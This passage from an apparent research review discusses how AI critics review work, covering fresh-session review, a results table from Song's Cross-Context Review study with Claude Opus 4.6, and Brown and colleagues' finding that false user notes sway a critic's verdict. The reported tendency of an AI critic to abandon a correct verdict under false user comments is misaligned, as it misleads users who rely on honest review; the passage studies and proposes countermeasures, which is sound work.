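The simplest remedy, which needs no training, is for software to copy the problem and the submission into a new conversation, leave out who wrote the work and what anyone thinks of it, and ask a neutral question. Khullar and colleagues' results support this for code a model wrote itself, since the AUROC was highest when the code appeared in a fresh user turn.

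A direct test of separate sessions had weaker results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, then inserted five errors into each. The model reviewed them under four conditions. F1 here measures how well the model's individual comments match the inserted errors.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, with only the work | 28.6% |
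| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| New session, with the work and the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically clear, and those two reviews also used different languages. An earlier version of the paper reported that a new session beat all the alternatives. Song narrowed the claim after finding that the ranking held in only one of three runs and that the records of another run could not be verified. The experiment is also a weak test of authorship because the model had not made the errors it was looking for.

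A neutral question also has a drawback, because it leaves out users' comments, which can be useful. A student who mentions that the answer key gives 15 for the space-station problem has told the critic something true and relevant. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced but did not eliminate the harm from false notes, and also discarded some of the corrections that accurate notes had produced. Software could instead get a first verdict from the critic without the user's comments, then show it the comments and require it to name the faulty step before changing its verdict.
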